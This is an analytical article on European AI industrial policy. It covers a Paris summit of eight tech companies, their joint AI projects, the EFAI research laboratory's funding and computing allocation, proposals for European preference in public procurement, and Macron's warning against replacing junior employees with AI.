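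The chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had already called for simpler AI rules on 5 May, according to Reuters' *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026). The European Tech Creators' *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call* puts the seven companies' combined revenue at €417 billion and their yearly research spending at over €40 billion. The executives also wanted merger rules that let European companies grow by buying one another, public support for flagship projects, and a permanent forum with political leaders.

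They seem to have got the forum quickly. By June they had a standing lobby group with direct access to von der Leyen, according to Creative Collaboration's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (2026). BMW had joined by the time of the Paris summit, bringing the group to eight members.

The May appeal overlapped with Macron's demands mainly on capital. The seven favoured "trusted technology" and homegrown innovation, but did not ask for public computing capacity or a rule that public bodies should buy European. Apart from Mistral, most of them buy AI computing and sell their own products worldwide, so they have less to gain than Mistral from such a rule and more to lose if other countries retaliate.

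### What the companies promised in Paris

Macron and Rob Jetten chaired the summit at the Élysée Palace on 2 December, after a joint seminar of their two governments. Von der Leyen, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Croatian prime minister Andrej Plenković also attended, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous.

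| Who | What they announced | Sum reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML | Computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models | None |
| BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML | Large centres to design AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots | None |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI for a new generation of low-emission aircraft | None |
| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations | None |
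| 80 companies | About 30 projects | Over €3 billion |
| Seven EU states and private partners | EFAI, a research laboratory | Over €1 billion |

The first project comes closest to Macron's demand for compute. ASML already owned a large stake in Mistral, so it has a better reason than most customers to help pay for the machines. But the new capacity has no stated size or date, so it may be part of the gigawatt that Mistral already wanted by 2029.

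The chip centres partly address Europe's dependence on foreign chips, which Macron's gigawatt of computing capacity would not reduce. A chip that steers a car has to react within milliseconds on very little power. It can't replace the Nvidia accelerators in a data centre, and a company that designs a chip still needs someone to manufacture it. Car chips are a sensible place to start because Europe is already fairly strong in them.

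Mistral takes part in three of the four joint projects, so it may gain some of the European customers Macron wanted for it. Airbus and ASML were already customers before the summit, so BMW and Siemens would matter more if they pay Mistral for models they would otherwise have bought from an American company. Ericsson, Nokia and SAP are not part of any of the four projects.

Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported the largest number of the day, that the eight companies' projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. Hürriyet Daily News describes this as the French presidency's estimate of additional European GDP by 2030 to 2035. It equals about 0.8% of the EU's economy and more than a third of the combined revenue of the seven companies that signed the May appeal. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from other businesses that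 use their products, so the forecast depends on adoption across the whole economy. Because it estimates benefits, it should not be added to any investment total.

The commitments with a stated figure total a little over €4 billion, about a twelfth of the cost of Macron's gigawatt. The 30 projects average €100 million each. It is unclear how much of this the 80 companies would have spent anyway, since companies often present existing plans at summits. EFAI's funding is more likely to be new, because its private partners committed their money to an organisation that did not yet exist.

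The summit also produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), which is separate from the Paris Call on AI safety of 9 November. It starts from a shared ambition, presents the industrial projects as evidence of "both the opportunity and the challenge", sets out conditions for success and ends with a joint call for action. The Élysée said the summit aimed for a change of scale in European technology, to be shown through concrete projects.

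In September, the two hosts had listed their conditions: simpler regulation, computing and energy infrastructure, capital, public purchasing, talent and international partnerships, according to the Government of the Netherlands. Under their plan, industry identifies projects and governments remove the obstacles to them. González (2026) reported in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* that the companies in Paris stressed two of these conditions, asking for faster bureaucracy and more money for infrastructure. Governments can speed up permits without waiting for the EU, but most of the EU money for infrastructure depends on the budget that leaders had failed to agree on six days earlier.

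### EFAI, the joint laboratory

The European Future AI Initiative is a non-profit research laboratory that will publish its work openly. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The founders want it for research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs more computing power than a university can provide. They also hope it will keep top researchers in Europe and that some will later start companies.

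The EU had been preparing something similar. In a Dailymotion video of a speech given shortly before the gigafactory call, the official who had presented the EU's sovereignty package promised a "European Frontier AI initiative" for advanced research and the next generation of models.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as working on frontier models and gives an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The official announcement, under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", puts more emphasis on what might come after today's models. EFAI's resources suit that aim much better than work on frontier models.

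Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples that part of the work. Some newer designs compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. Doubling the length only doubles the work, but the model may lose a detail it needs later. Other researchers, including LeCun, train "world models" that learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, which could be useful for robots. None of these approaches has yet displaced the transformer in the leading chatbots, and a laboratory that tries several of them should expect most to fail.

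#### The money

According to the official text, the first stage will provide more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years, and the remaining €200 million or more will presumably come from governments and the EU. The named partners are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the Schwarz Group, and AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in accelerators.

AMD has a good commercial reason to take part. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and AMD could sell more of its own if a well-known laboratory made its methods run well on them. Europe would gain a second supplier, which would improve its sovereignty even though both suppliers are American. If AMD contributes partly in chips, however, the laboratory will have less cash for staff than the headline figure suggests.

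The private money comes to €160 million a year. If each researcher costs €400,000 a year including support staff and offices, the whole sum would employ 400 people, enough for a large research institute. But the funding is less than 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and American companies have offered individual researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. EFAI can't match those packages, and as a non-profit it can't offer shares. It will have to attract people by offering freedom to publish, interesting problems and plenty of computing time.

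LeCun's own start-up in Paris, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to work on world models. So private investors will sometimes fund long-term research on new designs in Europe, at least when someone as famous as LeCun leads it. The case for EFAI is stronger for ideas without a famous researcher behind them, and for results that a company would keep secret.

#### The computing time

Participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. One GPU-hour is one accelerator working for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual allocation equals about 11,400 accelerators running without pause (100,000,000 ÷ 8,760). If repairs and gaps between jobs limit useful work to 85% of the time, EFAI would need about 13,400 accelerators, close to the number Mistral bought with its bank loan in March.

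The announcement counts hours without fixing the type of chip. If the hours are on H100s rather than newer, faster chips, the yearly allowance would cover the following:

| Training run | GPU-hours needed | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | About 42,000 | About 2,400 |
| 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | About 4.2 million | About 24 |
| A model that takes as much computing as Grok 4 | About 350 million | One every three and a half years |

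This is a generous allowance for testing new designs. A team could try hundreds of ideas on small models, repeat the best few dozen at a larger size, and still have enough left for several commercial-scale runs. Testing at several sizes matters because a design that beats the transformer on a small model often loses its advantage on a large one, and few university groups can afford the large runs needed to check. But the allowance is far too small for a team to compete with the leading American developers on their largest models.

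At a market price of €2 an hour, the computing time would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over the five years, which is more than the private partners have committed. It is also the least firm part of the package, since the participating countries are only "planning" to provide it.

Even if they do, EFAI will take computing time from the university researchers and start-ups that already compete for it at the EU's AI factories, unless governments buy new accelerators. JUPITER, the largest of these factories, could supply at most 210 million H100 hours a year. EFAI would take nearly half of that, or a smaller share of several machines. Spreading the hours over machines in several countries would be fairer, but would suit only the smaller experiments.

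#### Control and results

EFAI will take the legal form of a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), which lets at least three EU countries run a joint project as a single legal body. The Commission must approve each EDIC and promised to speed up the process. When leaders "officially launched" EFAI in December, it still needed legal status, computing time and staff.

Governments hold the majority of votes in such a consortium, which protects the public interest but may tempt each of the seven countries to push for a site, a director or a share of the jobs. A laboratory with 400 people in one or two cities would probably produce more than one with 60 in each of seven capitals, because researchers learn from colleagues who work nearby. The founders could reduce this risk by agreeing on a location and a scientific director before anything else.

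If EFAI openly publishes a much better design, American and Chinese companies can read about it on the same day as Mistral, and they have far more chips to exploit it with. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its best-known products on it. Europe would still benefit from cheaper and better models, and from the people who invented the design and know the details that papers leave out. Whether those people start companies in Europe depends on the capital and customers available to them when they leave EFAI.

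OpenAI also shows how hard it can be to stay a non-profit. It began as one in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computing it wanted. EFAI is more likely to remain a non-profit if it sticks to research and leaves training very large commercial models to companies.

### European preference in public buying

Public bodies in the EU spend over €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, about 14% of GDP. AI and cloud services are a small part of this, but governments can be especially useful customers for young companies because they sign long contracts and rarely go bankrupt.

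European preference would change how public bodies choose suppliers. Current EU law requires them to treat eligible bidders equally, so they normally cannot reject a company for its nationality. A World Trade Organization agreement gives American companies similar rights in the contracts it covers. China has not joined that agreement, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that companies from countries without such a deal cannot insist on equal treatment. A ministry can therefore exclude a Chinese supplier more easily than an American one, but American companies supply most of Europe's cloud services.

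There are exceptions for national security, and a buyer can always set requirements that fit the job. Any ministry could now grade bidders on their sovereignty, as the Commission did in a €180 million tender for cloud services that it opened in October 2025. The criteria included bidders' exposure to foreign law and their supply chains.

A general preference could take several forms. Suppose a ministry wants an AI service for its staff, an American company bids €10 million and a European one bids €11.5 million:

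| Rule | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Price preference: add 20% to foreign bids when comparing | The American bid counts as €12 million and the European one wins | The ministry pays €1.5 million more |
| At least 60% European content by cost | The European bid may fail, because American hardware can be 44% of the cost of computing capacity | The rule measures where money goes and ignores who controls the service |
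| Supplier must be free from foreign legal control | Only the European company qualifies | A single bidder has little reason to keep its price down |
| A fifth of yearly AI spending must go to European suppliers | Either can win this contract | The ministry may fill the quota with whatever is easiest to buy |

The content rule suits AI badly, even though it looks moderate. A European operator with a data centre full of Nvidia chips would reach only about 56%, roughly the same as an American cloud company with the same machines in Frankfurt. A rule about legal control fits the aim of sovereignty better, because American law can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. A European supplier without American owners or operations is much less exposed to such an order.

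#### The proposals and their progress

In spring 2026 the Commission was preparing new rules for public purchasing and considering quotas and local-content requirements, according to Euractiv's *Marchés publics*. The Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the sovereignty package, is the more specific proposal for cloud and AI. In September France and the Netherlands backed "targeted and proportionate" European content criteria for public purchases of digital services and for public aid. They also asked for strong protection of sensitive data from foreign laws.

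The Commission presented the package around June 2026. The EU's first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to law. At that pace the new act would apply from about the start of 2028, with the first tenders some months later. Macron wanted his gigawatt running by the end of 2028, so its operators would have to raise most of their money before they knew how much public business to expect.

#### What it would cost

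The higher price of a European AI product can be a much smaller cost than the working time lost if the product is also worse. A ministry with 10,000 office staff who each use an AI assistant at €360 a year would pay an extra €540,000 a year if the European product cost 15% more. If the product were also worse and each employee lost an hour a week, they would lose 2.5% of their working time. For staff who cost €60,000 each, that time is worth €15 million a year, almost 28 times the extra spending on the product.

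Buyers lose little by favouring a European product that is about as good as its rivals, but they lose a lot if it is worse. A sensible rule would let buyers test the products first and apply the preference only to those that meet a set standard. That would keep some pressure on European developers to improve. Switching cloud providers also costs money, because the buyer has to rebuild systems and retrain staff, but a buyer can reduce that cost by switching when an old system is due for replacement.

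#### Supporters and opponents

Many European technology suppliers support a preference for European products. In March 2025, a group that included Dassault Systèmes and the Swiss email company Proton warned that Europe would depend almost completely on foreign technology in less than three years, according to GZERO Media's *Europe’s biggest companies want to buy European*. The group called for a "EuroStack", a European supply chain for digital technology.

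Support from customers is better evidence, because they would have to use the products. In their *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty*, four associations of business technology users, Beltug (Belgium), Cigref (France), CIO Platform Nederland (the Netherlands) and Voice (Germany), call for a clear preference in public purchasing. For private companies like their own members, however, they ask for incentives, including tax breaks, and shared advice on changing suppliers.

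Governments are more divided. In 2022 Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands were among the opponents of a French-backed plan to reserve the highest EU security label for cloud companies free from foreign control. They feared higher prices, less choice and trouble with Washington. In late 2025 Ireland and Sweden also urged caution about broader "Made in Europe" rules. The Dutch signature of September 2026 is therefore one of Macron's more useful gains, even with the qualifier "targeted and proportionate".

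American cloud companies also object, through trade associations such as CCIA Europe, that the location of a supplier's headquarters is a poor test of its security. The objection is reasonable for ordinary cyberattacks, since the largest providers spend heavily on defending their systems. It is weaker for orders from the US government, because American companies are subject to US law however good their security is.

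Retaliation is a serious concern for several of the Tech Creators. In December 2025 the US trade representative's office named Mistral, SAP and Siemens among companies that could face fees or restrictions in response to EU digital rules. Ericsson and Nokia earn a large part of their revenue in North America, where they have also gained from the United States shutting their Chinese competitor Huawei out of its networks on security grounds. A European rule that addresses a specific risk, such as foreign access to health records, would be easier to defend to Washington than one that simply favours European companies.

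### Faster investment and junior jobs

Macron closed the summit by saying that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that he was "clearly convinced that we can win this race". Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported the next day that he had called for more public and private money for AI. He also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models.

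The warning addresses a real problem. A company that replaces a junior programmer who costs €50,000 a year with €5,000 of AI tools saves €45,000 at once, but years later it has nobody to promote into senior jobs. It can try to hire people whom other companies have trained, but if most employers do the same, too few will train juniors. A company has little reason to solve this alone, since the juniors it trains can leave for a competitor.

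It is also in tension with his search for customers. Mensch reckons that customers must get about twice as much value from AI as they pay for it. For many employers, the easiest value to measure is a smaller wage bill. If companies take Macron's advice, they will have to find the value in better products or more output per employee, which takes longer to show up in the accounts. France can influence hiring more directly through the bonus it pays employers for taking on apprentices, but in 2025 it cut the bonus for larger companies from €6,000 to €2,000 to save money.
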